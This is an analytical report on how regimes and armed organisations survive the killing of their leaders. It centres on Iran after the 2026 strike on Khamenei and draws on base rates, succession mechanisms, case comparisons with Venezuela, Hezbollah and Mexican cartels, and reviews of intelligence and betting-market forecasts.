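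Downes's findings don't show how often a regime survives the loss of its leader, because he counts removing the leader alone as regime change. According to a summary by PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute, he distinguishes three types of imposed regime change: the intervener removes only the leader, removes the leader and builds new institutions, or restores an earlier regime. Under Geddes and colleagues' definition, the first type may not be a regime change at all. According to a review of the book in Responsible Statecraft, that type is the most common and the most likely to fail and to end in civil war.

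A second difficulty is that the list contains only successes, so it can't be used to estimate how often forcible attempts to change a regime work. In a review of related research for ISSF, a scholarly forum on international security, one critic noted that such a list omits dozens of these attempts because it includes only cases where an outside power removed the incumbent.

**With an invasion.** No study here gives a survival rate for regimes after an invading army removes their leader. Survival must be rare when the invaders take the capital and mean to replace the government, as in Cambodia in 1979, Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003. But Iran's regime survived in 1941, by Geddes and colleagues' classification, when British and Soviet troops invaded and forced Reza Shah to abdicate in favour of his son.

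**Without an invasion.** There is no survival rate for these cases either, and they vary widely. *The Regime Change Temptation in Venezuela*, by O'Rourke and Downes, draws on an earlier study of 64 covert American attempts to change regimes during the Cold War. Support for foreign dissidents toppled the government in about 10% of cases. Attempts to assassinate leaders repeatedly failed, most famously against Fidel Castro. Coups worked better, including those in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954. These are success rates for whole operations, so they include many cases in which the leader never lost power.

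Where regimes fell without an invasion, people inside the country were usually ready to take over by force. Army officers did so in Iran in 1953 and in Guatemala, and Libyan rebels advanced under Western air cover in 2011. *An Unlearned Lesson* (Jackson, 2026) includes the Iranian coup and Libya among five earlier attempts at regime change in the Middle East. It warns that these cases differ from the war on Iran in important ways, particularly because three of the five involved full ground invasions. Before 2026, foreign powers had very rarely removed a head of state with a raid or an air strike alone, so there were too few cases to support a percentage.

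### Rules, parties and soldiers

The risk of collapse differs widely between regimes. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that 22% of highly personalised dictatorships, which lack a strong party or military, collapsed when the leader died, compared with 6% of institutionalised ones. Recent coups or protests also raised the risk.

Written succession rules help by giving the elite an obvious candidate to agree on, but Uzbekistan's elite agreed on a successor without following theirs. Hereditary rule settles the succession more firmly. In one of Lachapelle and colleagues' models, monarchies had about a fifth of the hazard of collapse of comparable autocracies, and regimes with a ruling party had a little over a third. Purely military regimes had more than twice the hazard.

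Founding a party does not by itself protect a dictator's regime. Guinea had a ruling party, a legislature and regular elections under Ahmed Sékou Touré, but the regime fell within days of his death in 1984. The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way argue that a party's formal existence is almost no guide to its strength. In *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* (2022), the opening chapter of their book *Revolution and Dictatorship*, they note that Pakistan's party-based regime fell quickly in 1958 and Ghana's in 1966, while Cuba's revolutionaries governed for six years before they set up a Communist Party.

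They look instead at the regime's origins. Most armies can abandon a ruler and keep their jobs under the next one. An army has less to gain by changing sides if revolutionaries built it from scratch and the same people run both the army and the party. Cuba's civilian leaders didn't have to worry about controlling the military because they commanded it.

### Regimes born of revolution

Under Levitsky and Way's narrow definition of a social revolution, a mass movement from outside the state must violently overthrow the old regime, the old army and police must collapse or be crippled, and the new rulers must try to transform society. Military coups don't count, nor do protests that leave the state intact, such as Tunisia's in 2011. Of 355 autocracies established since 1900, 18 emerged from such revolutions, including Iran's. They also found two others that collapsed within months, in Finland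 in 1918 and Hungary in 1919.

About 71% of revolutionary regimes lasted at least 30 years, compared with 19% of other autocracies. The World's *Revolutions and lasting change* (2020) reports that revolutionary regimes lasted nearly 40 years on average and the others 15. By Levitsky and Way's dates, the 18 revolutionary regimes had been in power for a total of about 700 years by 2015, and nine had ended. That is a 1.3% chance of ending each year, compared with roughly 5.8% for other autocracies.

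Their explanation is that new rulers who seize property, attack religion or export their revolution provoke armed resistance at home and abroad. Of the 20 revolutions, 17 led to a civil or foreign war. Some regimes lose that war, but those that win emerge with a united ruling elite, strong and loyal security forces, and few surviving rivals. These three "pillars" protect the regime against defections, coups and mass protest.

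The succession to Lenin illustrates the first pillar. Leon Trotsky was a hero of the revolution and despised Stalin, but he pledged loyalty to Stalin's ruling group even after it shut him out. He and other dissidents feared that a split would help the Soviet Union's foreign enemies.

Other revolutionary regimes have also survived the loss of a leader. Stalin, Mao, Ho Chi Minh, Tito, Enver Hoxha and Ruhollah Khomeini all died in office, and none of their regimes ended within five years. Killings are rarer, but rebels killed Mexico's president, Venustiano Carranza, in 1920, and a bodyguard shot dead Algeria's head of state, Mohamed Boudiaf, in 1992. Levitsky and Way count both regimes as continuing after the killings.

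Those two cases also show how much the count depends on how researchers code regime breakdown. In Mexico, the rebels who overthrew Carranza took his place, and another researcher might have counted that as the end of one regime and the start of another. Algeria's army had staged a coup five months before Boudiaf's death, and Lachapelle and colleagues test the effect of treating that coup as a breakdown in their supplement. They also test whether South Yemen, North Korea and Zimbabwe should count as revolutionary, and whether Rwanda should not.

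Coders know how long each regime lasted when they judge whether its rulers made a serious effort at "radical" change, which could bias their judgment. Adding the two short-lived revolutions in Finland and Hungary weakens the result, but revolutionary regimes still have 35% of the hazard of other regimes, or 52% after the researchers adjust for regime type (party-based, military, personalist or monarchical).

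The small number of cases is a bigger problem. The supplement reports the hazard ratio between revolutionary and other regimes as the researchers leave out the longest-lived revolutionary regimes one after another.

| Regimes left out | Hazard ratio | Hazard ratio, adjusted for regime type |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Mexico, Soviet Union, China, Vietnam | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Those four, Cuba and Algeria | 0.47 | 0.71 |

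The last figure in the right-hand column is not statistically distinguishable from no effect (p = 0.38). The test is harsh because it drops the cases that best support the theory and keeps all those that contradict it. Controlling for parties is also harsh, because revolutions often produce strong parties, so the control removes part of the effect the theory predicts. Still, the result shows that the headline numbers depend heavily on a handful of regimes, most of them communist.

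Martin Dimitrov, a political scientist who studies communist regimes, takes up that last point in a review of *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2023). Only six regimes in the book had all three pillars, and five of them were unquestionably communist. Levitsky and Way also exclude 13 regimes as foreign-controlled. Nine of those were communist, including six in Eastern Europe that lasted for decades even though most scholars don't consider them revolutionary. Communism could therefore explain some of the revolutionary regimes' durability. Lachapelle and colleagues still found a large revolutionary effect after adjusting for communist rule, but their analysis left out the excluded regimes.

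The evidence for the second pillar is mixed. Revolutionary regimes had about 43% less risk of a coup attempt in a given year, which fits the idea that their forces are loyal. The evidence that revolutions produce unusually large armies is weaker. The supplement compares each of six countries with a "synthetic" version built from a weighted blend of similar countries that had no revolution. On average, armies were larger than in the synthetic version after the revolutions in Cuba and Rwanda, but not in Cambodia, China, Iran or Nicaragua.

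Iran is an atypical case. Dimitrov lists it with Mexico as a regime that lasted a very long time without having all three pillars. Revolutionary regimes can also be destroyed early, as those in Hungary, Cambodia and Afghanistan were by foreign armies with troops on the ground.

### Venezuela after Maduro

In January 2026, eight weeks before the strike on Khamenei, US forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and took him to the United States. At first it was unclear who would rule. The US government announced that it would run the country itself, and within days Toft (2026) warned in *Can the US 'run' Venezuela?* that Washington was setting itself a trap by saying so.

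Delcy Rodríguez, Maduro's vice-president, took over from him. Tocci (2026), in *Decapitation Without Collapse*, describes a tacit bargain in which the Chavista regime, named after Maduro's predecessor Hugo Chávez, gave Trump access to oil in exchange for its survival. The opposition gained much less. Puerta Riera and Ziabari (2026), in *The Exiles Who Sold Trump's Wars*, write that Venezuelan émigrés helped make the case for intervention and that Trump then dropped them.

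Venezuela had the first two of the five possible outcomes of a leadership strike. A new leader took over and the state changed its behaviour, but it did not collapse. The new president came from the same movement, which kept control of the government.

Venezuela's regime is better described as having survived with a large change in policy, because Rodríguez's group still held the offices, the courts and the army. The strongest argument against this is that Geddes and colleagues' definition of a regime includes the rules about who influences policy. Those rules have arguably changed if Washington now decides Venezuela's oil policy and could veto its next president. Levitsky and Way's exclusion of foreign-controlled regimes also shows that researchers do treat outside control as a difference in kind. But giving way under threat does not necessarily mean that foreigners run the government.

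Whether the raid was "regime change" depends on the definition, as with Trump's claim about Iran. It counts as a success by Downes's standard, as a removal of a leader alone, but it was not a regime change by the standard of Geddes and colleagues.

The verdict could also change with time. Responsible Statecraft's *Venezuela blowback may have a long fuse. It always does* (2026) argues that earlier American interventions in Latin America led to revolutions and insurgencies years later. Speaking to CNN about Maduro's capture, Downes said that an apparent immediate success can become a long-term failure (remarks republished by Defense Priorities). It is too early to judge a ten-year forecast of civil war in Venezuela.

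RUSI's *Missing Intelligence* argues that the ease of the operation inflated Trump's expectations for Iran. But the raid left the targeted regime in place, so it gave little reason to expect Iran's to fall. It did show that a surviving regime might give in, but Tocci thought this less likely in Iran, where hostility to the United States and Israel is part of the state's founding identity.

For forecasting collapse alone, that difference favors Venezuela's regime in one way and Iran's in another. Venezuela's regime could trade oil for its survival, whereas Iran's would probably have to fight to survive. But Chávez first won power in an election, so his movement falls outside Levitsky and Way's group of revolutionary regimes, and their theory would give Iran's regime better odds of surviving pressure.

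### Base rates for Iran on 28 February 2026

A forecaster looking for a starting point that day could have chosen from these classes.

| Reference class | Chance that the regime ends | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary regime, ordinary year | About 1% a year | Ignores the strike |
| Natural death, institutionalised regime | 6% | Peacetime, and only one death |
| Natural death, any autocracy | 13% by the following year | The same |
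| Natural death, highly personalised regime | 22% | Iran had strong institutions beyond the leader |
| Any leadership change in an autocracy | About 45% | Includes coups and revolutions |
| Any exit except natural death | 57% by the following year | Many regimes were already falling |
| Assassination | No rate | Known effect is on democracy, not regime survival |
| Foreign removal with an invasion | No rate | No army was marching on Tehran |
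| Foreign removal without an invasion | No rate | Few cases, though Venezuela's regime survived |

The two highest figures are the hardest to defend because they are based on cases where a country's own generals or crowds brought down the ruler, and nobody in Iran had done that. The 1% figure is no better, because it is calculated as if the day of the strike were like any other.

A low but reasonable estimate would start with that 1% and multiply it by about two and a half, because autocracies fall at about that multiple of their usual rate in the year or so after a ruler dies naturally. That would give Iran roughly 3%. A high estimate would start with the 6% for institutionalised regimes and add the 28 points implied by Jones and Olken's result, for a total of about 34%. The defensible range for collapse within a year therefore ran from about 3% to 35%.

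Within that range, 10% to 15% would have been a sensible starting estimate. Iran's institutions and revolutionary origins were reasons to choose a figure near the bottom. The reasons to go higher were that the attackers were still bombing, that they had killed an estimated 40 officials along with Khamenei, according to RUSI, and that Iran had seen mass protests in recent years. To justify 50%, a forecaster would have needed evidence from inside Iran, such as commanders changing sides or an armed opposition able to take the capital.

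## How do organisations keep working after their leaders are killed?

Iran's regime was still in power nine months after the strike on Khamenei. His son Mojtaba was supreme leader, and officers of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (the Guard), the force that protects the revolution, dominated decisions about the war. The regime survived more because of its ordinary institutions than because of mosaic defence, the doctrine of decentralised command that some writers credit. That doctrine may have helped Iran keep firing in the first days.

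### Four mechanisms

Leaders can arrange the succession in advance by settling who will choose the next leader, who will hold power in the meantime and which offices the new leader will inherit. When the leader dies, the interim leaders take over, the electors meet to choose a successor, and officials who want to keep their jobs know whom to obey. The arrangement can fail if the attacker also kills the heir or the electors, or if a powerful faction rejects the choice.

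Commanders can delegate authority to local units before a war by giving each one a territory, its own supplies and general instructions about what to attack. A unit that loses contact with headquarters follows those instructions instead of waiting for orders. It can keep fighting, but it can't easily coordinate with other units or find out that the policy has changed.

An organisation with a deep pool of trained staff can replace the people it loses. A deputy takes over from a dead commander, someone else takes over from the deputy, and retired officers fill the gaps. Speed matters as much as the number of candidates. Suppose an attacker needs K days on average to kill whoever holds a post, and filling it again takes R days. Someone then holds the post for this share of the time:

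K / (K + R)

If K is 60 and R is 5, the post is occupied 92% of the time. If K is 10 and R is 20, it is occupied only 33% of the time, however many candidates are waiting. The formula leaves out the quality of the replacements, which tends to fall as the most experienced people die.

Finally, an organisation can split into successor groups. Its lieutenants each control some of the fighters, money or territory, and the leader settles their disputes. Without the leader, some of them break away or fight each other, and the winners continue its activities under new names, though the original organisation may not survive.

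### Succession and replacement in Iran

Under Iran's constitution, the Assembly of Experts, an elected body of clerics, chooses the supreme leader. A three-man council holds the leader's powers until the Assembly decides. In 1989 the Assembly chose Ali Khamenei the day after Khomeini died. In 2026 it took eight days, choosing Mojtaba Khamenei on 8 March while the bombing continued, according to War on the Rocks' *What's Going On In Iran?* (2026), a running chronology of the war.

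The Guard seems to have decided the result. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, reports in *The Militant Republic of Iran* (2026) that four current and former Guard commanders pressed Assembly members to pick Mojtaba and threatened some of them and their families. The group's *Iran Update Evening Special Report, March 16, 2026* cites a New York Times account of the campaign based on interviews with 12 Iranians, including officials, clerics and Guard members. The formal procedure still mattered because it produced a single leader with a recognised title and gave rival factions a reason to accept him.

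The strike that killed Ali Khamenei also injured his successor, Mojtaba, and killed Mojtaba's wife and son, according to *Tehran Games* (Azizi, 2026). Mojtaba has not appeared in public or in audio or video broadcasts since then, and he communicates through written messages and deputies. A regime that depended on its leader's personal authority would struggle to function this way for nine months.

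The military posts show how replacement worked. Most of the details in this table come from the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, August 10, 2026*.

| Post | Holder when the war began | Successor | Successor's background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard commander | Mohammad Pakpour | Ahmad Vahidi, in practice from 28 February | The Guard's deputy commander |
| Chief of the general staff | Abdol Rahim Mousavi | Ali Abdollahi, from March | Head of the wartime headquarters |
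| Secretary of the Supreme National Security Council | Ali Larijani | Mohammad Bagher Zolghadr, then Mohsen Rezaei from 9 August | Both Guard veterans |
| Guard navy commander | Alireza Tangsiri | Ali Ozmaei, from 4 July | Former deputy commander of two naval regions |

Vahidi took over on the day Pakpour died and was still in command in September, so the Guard's top post was hardly ever empty. Lower down, the regime brought back old men. Rezaei, who is 72, first commanded the Guard in 1981. The Guard's new deputy commander, Mostafa Izadi, led its ground forces from 1989 to 1992. The regime had many possible replacements, but not all of them were good. Hossein Taeb, who now runs the Basij, the Guard's volunteer militia, is a man Ali Khamenei dismissed for incompetence in 2022.

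The replacements also shifted power towards the Guard. Anonymous sources told the opposition outlet Iran International that by the end of March Vahidi had blocked all of President Masoud Pezeshkian's candidates for intelligence minister (*IRGC takes de facto control of Iran government amid deepening power struggle*, 2026). Events in April were a clearer sign. The foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, announced on 17 April that the Strait of Hormuz was completely open to commercial shipping, but the next day the Guard's navy attacked several commercial ships and declared the strait closed to all vessels. The Institute for the Study of War concluded in its *Iran Update Special Report, April 18, 2026* that Vahidi's circle had probably taken control of Iran's negotiating position, at least temporarily.

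In August Mojtaba formally appointed Vahidi, Abdollahi, Taeb and others. The Institute for the Study of War thinks the appointments mostly confirmed an arrangement that had existed for months, though it could not verify that Mojtaba made them himself.

### The war from February to December

The main dates, mostly from War on the Rocks, are these.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February | US and Israeli strikes kill Khamenei and other leaders; Iran fires on Israel, US bases and Gulf Arab states |
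| 8 March | The Assembly of Experts chooses Mojtaba Khamenei |
| 17 March | Larijani dies, another loss at the top of the wartime government |
| 7 April | The United States and Iran agree to a ceasefire |
| 13 April | The US Navy begins to blockade Iranian ports |
| Early June | Israel and Iran, then the United States and Iran, step up their attacks |
| 17 June | The US and Iranian presidents sign a memorandum to stop fighting and reopen the strait |
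| 10 July | After Iranian attacks on ships and US strikes, Trump declares the ceasefire over |
| 1 August | Trump holds off on new strikes to allow negotiations |
| Early September | Both sides resume limited exchanges of fire |
| 30 November | Rezaei sets out Iran's terms on CNN |

In November talks were stalled and both sides were still exchanging strikes, though far less intensely than in the first weeks, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). Rezaei told CNN that the Strait of Hormuz would stay closed until Washington accepted seven conditions, including an end to the blockade. In early December Iran was still claiming that tankers had hit mines there, according to CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*.

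The word "closed" overstates Iran's control. Weekly summaries from the Institute for the Study of War, collected in Babel Street's *Iran Conflict Updates* (2026), describe oil flows approaching prewar levels in late October and substantial traffic in early November with US military help. War on the Rocks reported on 30 October that commercial shipping was far below prewar levels, so the size of the recovery is disputed. According to the Institute's summaries, the blockade was severely limiting Iran's own petroleum exports.

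Iran has therefore had several of the outcomes that can follow a leadership strike, but not collapse. It has a new leader and a harder line, and the war has weakened its armed forces and economy.

### Where mosaic defence came from

The Guard announced mosaic defence in 2005. The doctrine's lead author was Mohammad Ali Jafari, who then ran the Guard's strategy centre and became the Guard's commander two years later. The United States had just invaded two of Iran's neighbours, Afghanistan and Iraq, and Jafari was planning for an American invasion of Iran.

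Michael Connell, an Iran specialist at the Center for Naval Analyses, described Iran's plan for resisting an American invasion in *Iran's Military Doctrine*, written around 2010. The Revolutionary Guard had reorganised into 31 commands, one for the city of Tehran and one for each of the 30 provinces that existed at the time. This would give local commanders more freedom to respond and make it harder for an enemy to disable the whole force by hitting its headquarters. The regular army would meet the invaders first. As American supply lines stretched into the interior, small cells that had stayed behind would attack them, while Guard units and the Basij fought from the cities and mountains.

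Modern Diplomacy's *No One Behind the Wheel* (2026) dates the main reorganisation to September 2008 and says each provincial corps could conduct operations in its own area without permission from the centre. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Jafari also used the spread of Guard units across cities and towns to position them against protesters.

Mosaic defence was a plan for the Guard's ground forces to resist an invading army. Nobody invaded Iran in 2026, and Iran fought mainly with missiles, drones and attacks on shipping, so its performance did not test the central part of the plan.

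### Did mosaic defence work in 2026?

Araghchi offered this explanation on the second day of the war, before Iran had survived it. In a post quoted by To Vima's *Tehran's Mosaic*, he wrote, "Bombings in our capital have no impact on our ability to conduct war," and added that "Decentralized Mosaic Defense" would let Iran decide when and how the war ended. By May, Small Wars Journal (2026) was crediting the doctrine for Iran's endurance.

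The most direct evidence also comes from Araghchi. In an Al Jazeera interview on 1 March, quoted in Arab Times' *Iran's military units are acting independently* (2026), he described Iran's units as "independent and somehow isolated" and acting on general instructions given in advance, which closely matches delegated authority. But he was answering questions about attacks on Gulf states, including Oman, which had been mediating between Iran and the United States, and he had an obvious motive to deny that the government had ordered the attacks. His post that day also claimed that the doctrine gave Iran control over how the war would end, which is hard to reconcile with units choosing their own targets.

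Iran's speed is also consistent with delegation. Iran attacked all six Gulf Arab states on the first day, as Ewers and Tabatabai note in *How the Iran War Confirmed, Contradicted, and Complicated U.S. Policy*. Local commanders following standing instructions could have done this, but so could a surviving headquarters carrying out a prepared plan.

A document described by Iran International suggests that the Guard's missile force planned to operate from many ordinary-looking sites and kept records of access routes and property owners. This is good evidence that the Guard dispersed its launch sites, but it doesn't show who could order a launch, since crews at dispersed sites could still have needed orders from Tehran.

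Other reports suggest that some cut-off units stopped fighting. Anonymous sources told Israel Hayom that many units had lost contact with the top leadership and that some had stopped functioning as a result (*Iranian military units cut off from regime leadership*, 2026). The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, March 24, 2026* cites Israeli military intelligence reports of low morale and absenteeism in the missile units, and of some soldiers refusing to go to launch sites. But Israel also said that Iranian commanders had moved into mobile command posts after losing fixed ones (*Israel says it struck IRGC ground forces base, mobile command post*, Iran International, 2026), which, if true, means they were still trying to direct the fighting.

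These claims come from one side of the war and deserve the same suspicion as Araghchi's. None of the accounts documents a particular unit that lost contact, kept fighting under its old instructions and fought about as well as before, which would be strong evidence for the doctrine. Dispersed launch sites and advance instructions probably helped Iran to keep firing in early March, but it is unknown whether the 31 provincial commands made much difference.

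### Was Iran decentralised?

Dispersed command lets local units keep firing missiles after a general is killed, because they can fight without orders. But a country still needs strong institutions to choose the next commanders, pay the soldiers, police the cities and agree to a ceasefire. 31 provincial commanders acting alone could not do that for a whole country.

The ceasefire of 7 April, though only a rough test, suggests that Iran's central leadership could still restrain most of its forces. Heavy exchanges of fire between Iran and the United States died down for nearly two months, which the government would have struggled to achieve if its units had been acting independently. The Guard navy's attacks on ships on 18 April were an exception, but the navy announced the closure and Vahidi's circle favoured it, so the attacks look more like a decision made at the top than a local commander's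 initiative.

Elisa Ewers and Ariane Tabatabai attribute the regime's survival to what they call a scaffolding of military, paramilitary and civilian institutions. In their view, the strikes severely weakened the regime, but these institutions preserved its monopoly on force inside Iran. This explanation accounts for the appointment of a new leader, the ceasefire and the continued control of territory, none of which follows from mosaic defence.

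Another possible explanation is that Iran's regime survived because nobody was ready to replace it. Security forces had crushed mass protests in January, killing thousands of people, and no invading army was on its way. The lack of a rival doesn't explain why the state kept working, but it does mean that its institutions faced an easier test than they would have with rebels outside Tehran.

Small, scattered units can still be centrally controlled. According to US-funded Arabic-language media cited in the Institute for the Study of War's August report, the Guard runs cells of five to ten Iraqi fighters who launch drones from different parts of Iraq. The cells bypass the leaders of their own militias and report directly to the head of the Guard's mission in Iraq. If this account is right, the Guard created the network to get tighter control.

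On 28 February 2026, a forecaster should have classified Iran as a centralised state with some delegated military command. Calling it simply a decentralised adversary attributes to dispersal the resilience that came from offices, budgets and police. Iran's survival fits Jordan's theory that bureaucracy makes an organisation resilient at least as well as it fits any theory about decentralisation.

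### Hezbollah after Nasrallah

Hezbollah, the Lebanese militant group and political party that Iran helped create, also survived the loss of its leader but was much weaker afterwards. In September 2024, Israel killed Hassan Nasrallah, who had led the group for 32 years. About a week later, it killed Hashem Safieddine, his expected successor. Hezbollah named Nasrallah's deputy, Naim Qassem, as leader at the end of October.

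By then Israel had also killed much of Hezbollah's military command. Syria's Assad regime, an important ally of Iran, collapsed in December 2024. Israel's attacks came too quickly for Hezbollah to fill posts and rebuild between losses, and unlike Iran, it had no state to govern or draw taxes from.

On 2 March 2026 Hezbollah fired rockets at an Israeli military site near Haifa in support of Iran, which showed that it had not collapsed. But its attacks were smaller and less intense than many experts would once have expected, and Ewers and Tabatabai called it "a shadow of its former self." Israel responded with heavy bombing and a larger ground operation. A ceasefire began in Lebanon on 16 April but did not end the fighting. In June Hezbollah rejected a deal between the Lebanese and Israeli governments that tied Israel's withdrawal to Hezbollah's disarmament.

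There is evidence that Hezbollah has been recovering since then. Reuters reported in October that Iran had sent tens of millions of dollars to help Hezbollah restock its arsenal and develop explosive drones, according to Israel National News' *Hezbollah rebuilding military capabilities with Iranian funding* (2026). The group was upgrading the drones to carry heavier payloads and rebuilding its forces in southern Lebanon, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Hezbollah preparing for war with Israel, upgrading explosive drones*. It also had enough people to send advisers to Yemen, where in early November they were helping the Houthis, another Iranian ally, with missiles, drones and naval systems, according to the summaries that Babel Street republished.

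Hezbollah's command structure has recovered less than its arsenal. The same Reuters reporting, in Ynet's *Hezbollah rebuilds drone arsenal with Iranian cash, braces for renewed war* (2026), describes a group struggling to restore its chain of command and replace its losses, with small units isolated at the front. In Naharnet's *Hezbollah rebuilding defensive, not offensive, capabilities* (2026), a Lebanese security source called talk of a recovery deliberately exaggerated and said the group was only fortifying its remaining defensive positions. Reuters' account, in which weapons are returning faster than commanders, is the most believable, because Israeli officials preparing for another war have reason to stress Hezbollah's recovery and Lebanese officials hoping to avoid one have reason to play it down.

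Hezbollah is also becoming more decentralised. Tal Beeri, a researcher at Israel's Alma Center, describes this change in *From a large terror army to a decentralized guerilla threat* (2026), and says it followed unprecedented damage. Hezbollah was closer to a conventional army when it lost Nasrallah, and it dispersed because Israel had broken that army. A researcher who looked only at its structure in late 2026 might mistakenly count it as a decentralised group that survived a leadership strike, because it was still hierarchical at the time of the strike.

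### How cartels split

The fourth mechanism is clearest in Mexico's drug cartels. In December 2009, Mexican marines killed Arturo Beltrán Leyva, who led the cartel named after his family. His brother Héctor and a senior enforcer, Edgar Valdez Villarreal, then fought for control, and smaller groups emerged from the cartel, including Guerreros Unidos and Los Rojos. A forecaster would have been largely right to predict the end of the Beltrán Leyva cartel, but wrong to expect its trade or the killing to end too.

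*The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico* (Calderón, Robles, Díaz-Cayeros and Magaloni, 2015) compares how violence changed in places where the government captured or killed a cartel figure with how it changed in similar places where the government did not. Some comparisons use a "synthetic" control built from other places where violence had followed the same earlier trend.

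Removing a cartel leader increased both cartel-related killings and homicides in the general population. Removing a lieutenant seemed to increase violence only in places on important trafficking routes. Most of the rise in cartel-related killings came in the first six months, while the rise in other homicides lasted longer. This may be because rival traffickers fight over the succession first, and smaller gangs with less access to the drug trade then turn to extortion and robbery.

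As with militant groups, the government may have found some cartel leaders because their organisations were already in trouble. Matching on earlier violence reduces this problem but can't remove it if a cartel began to split only weeks before the capture.

Something similar happened to the Sinaloa cartel more recently. US agents arrested one of its founders, Ismael Zambada, in July 2024, after a son of his former partner Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán brought him across the border. By September Zambada's faction was at war with the one led by Guzmán's sons. A betrayal inside the cartel caused both the arrest and the war, so the war can't be attributed to the arrest alone.

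In February 2026, six days before the strike on Khamenei, Mexican forces killed Nemesio Oseguera Cervantes, known as El Mencho, the head of the Jalisco New Generation Cartel. Within hours, its members blocked roads and burned vehicles in many Mexican states. That speed is evidence that local cells could act without him, but it is little help in predicting whether the cartel would split, because lieutenants who retaliate together can still fight each other over the succession later.

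### What adaptation costs

Organisations that adapt to leadership strikes usually lose some efficiency. In Iran, coordination slowed first. US and Israeli strikes on commanders made it harder for Iran to organise retaliation, according to New York Times reporting from late March cited by the Institute for the Study of War. In August, Iran tried to close gaps in its command by making six appointments in 48 hours, as Sharifi explains in *Iran's Khamenei Rebuilds A Command Structure Gutted By War*.

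That month Mojtaba also ordered the armed forces to finish merging the general staff and the wartime headquarters, which his father had separated in 2016. The Institute for the Study of War thinks the aim was faster decisions and better coordination between the Guard and the regular army. Iran's leaders apparently did not conclude from the war that they needed less central command, though a single headquarters could still delegate authority to local units.

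Delegation also weakens political control. Connell warned around 2010 that decentralising the Guard could cause unintended escalation, especially in the Persian Gulf. If Araghchi told the truth about Oman, such escalation had happened by the second day of the war, and it harmed a country Iran needed as a go-between. Experts told RFE/RL that scattered units are harder to destroy but could also fuel chaos.

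Rivalry is harder to measure. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, August 21, 2026* describes two camps. Pezeshkian, the parliament speaker Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf and other "realists" worry about the economy, and Pezeshkian said on August 21 that it would be better to end the war now. Vahidi's camp, the stronger of the two, opposes any concessions. In April, anti-regime media reported that Pezeshkian had accused Vahidi and Abdollahi of escalating attacks on Gulf states on their own authority.

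Cole Bucy, a former CIA analyst, thinks Western observers make too much of these quarrels. In *Tehran is a Different Beast Now* (2026), he argues that public infighting is normal in the Islamic Republic and that a shared sense of siege keeps it under control. He expects the differences to matter more if the regime survives for a few more years. So far, the factions have argued over negotiations for months without any of them trying to seize power, which supports his view. But the danger that unites them includes a blockade that is draining the economy, and the Atlantic Council's *Why Iran has not folded yet* (2026) argues that time is not on the new leaders' side.

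## What did analysts and betting markets expect in Iran in 2026?

Before the strikes, US intelligence analysts expected Iran's regime to survive Khamenei's death, while the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, reportedly thought an uprising could bring it down. A few days after the strikes, traders on the betting site Polymarket gave the regime about a 51% chance of falling by the end of 2026. The regime was still in power in early December.

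| Date in 2026 | Forecaster | Forecast | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | David Barnea, head of Mossad | Mossad could probably rouse the opposition within days, perhaps leading to collapse | Anonymous officials |
| February | US National Intelligence Council | A new government is unlikely after a small or a large campaign, even if the leaders die | Anonymous accounts of a classified report |
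| 2 March | J.P. Morgan | 65% chance of collapse or "irreversible degradation" | Public |
| First week of March | Polymarket traders | 13% chance of a fall by 31 March, 51% by 31 December | Public prices |
| 13 March | Israeli officials | The regime is "not cracking" | US diplomatic cable seen by the Washington Post |
| 21 March | Victor Davis Hanson, American historian | The regime falls within about four weeks | Public |

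### What the intelligence services expected

The National Intelligence Council, whose senior analysts write joint assessments for the 18 US intelligence agencies, finished a report on Iran about a week before the war. *Intel report warns large-scale war 'unlikely' to oust Iran's regime* (2026), a Washington Post article that ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes the report based on accounts from three people familiar with it. The analysts considered a narrow campaign against Iran's leaders and a broader one that also hit government institutions. In both cases, they expected the clerical and military establishment to respond to Khamenei's death by following its procedures for keeping power, and they thought the divided opposition was unlikely to take over. Two people gave the Associated Press a similar account (Price and Jalonick, 2026, *U.S. intel assessment*).

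The report is still classified, so its exact wording and its authors' confidence are unknown. The US agencies' writing standards define "unlikely" as a probability of 20% to 45%. If the analysts meant it that way, their forecast may not have been far below Polymarket's, but the people who described the report may have used the word loosely. The analysts don't seem to have considered an American ground invasion or a Kurdish rebellion.

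Some weeks before the strikes, the CIA reportedly thought that hardliners from the Revolutionary Guard could replace Khamenei. According to RUSI, this was one possibility among several. It was close to what happened, although the new supreme leader is a cleric the Guard backed, not one of its commanders.

The Mossad forecast is known mainly from a New York Times report of 22 March, based on interviews with more than a dozen officials, many of whom were anonymous. According to the summary in Ynet's *Ambitious Mossad plan to spark Iran uprising seems to fall short*, Barnea told Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, that Israel could quickly help stir up opposition, which might cause widespread unrest and even bring down the government. He also discussed the idea with senior Trump administration officials in January.

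Accounts differ on how confident Barnea was. *Israele pensava di poter fomentare una ribellione all'interno dell'Iran. Sbagliava di grosso*, an Italian translation of the Times article by Mazzetti, Barnes and colleagues, reports his forecast that Mossad would "probably" be able to galvanise the opposition within days. Just Security's *How Good is Our Intelligence on Iran?* describes this as a promise of a quick and successful uprising. In SpyTalk's *Israelis Offer New Details on Joint Regime-Change Strategy*, former Israeli intelligence officials say Mossad assured Trump that the joint plan would *eventually* lead to collapse. The forecast of a revolt within days had clearly failed by the end of March, but the forecast of eventual collapse had no deadline by which to judge it.

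These officials said the plan also included a ground invasion by Iranian and Iraqi Kurdish forces under American and Israeli air cover. The invasion never happened, and in early March Trump said he had told Kurdish leaders to stay out. If Barnea's forecast assumed a Kurdish invasion, the war didn't fully test it, though a forecast that depends on an ally's cooperation should allow for the chance that the ally refuses.

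The closest thing to on-the-record confirmation came in June, when Israel Hayom (2026) quoted an interview with the head of Mossad's influence division, identified only as "O." He or she said the agency had understood that the war would end with the regime's collapse. This confirms Mossad's goal, but not how likely the agency thought it was to succeed.

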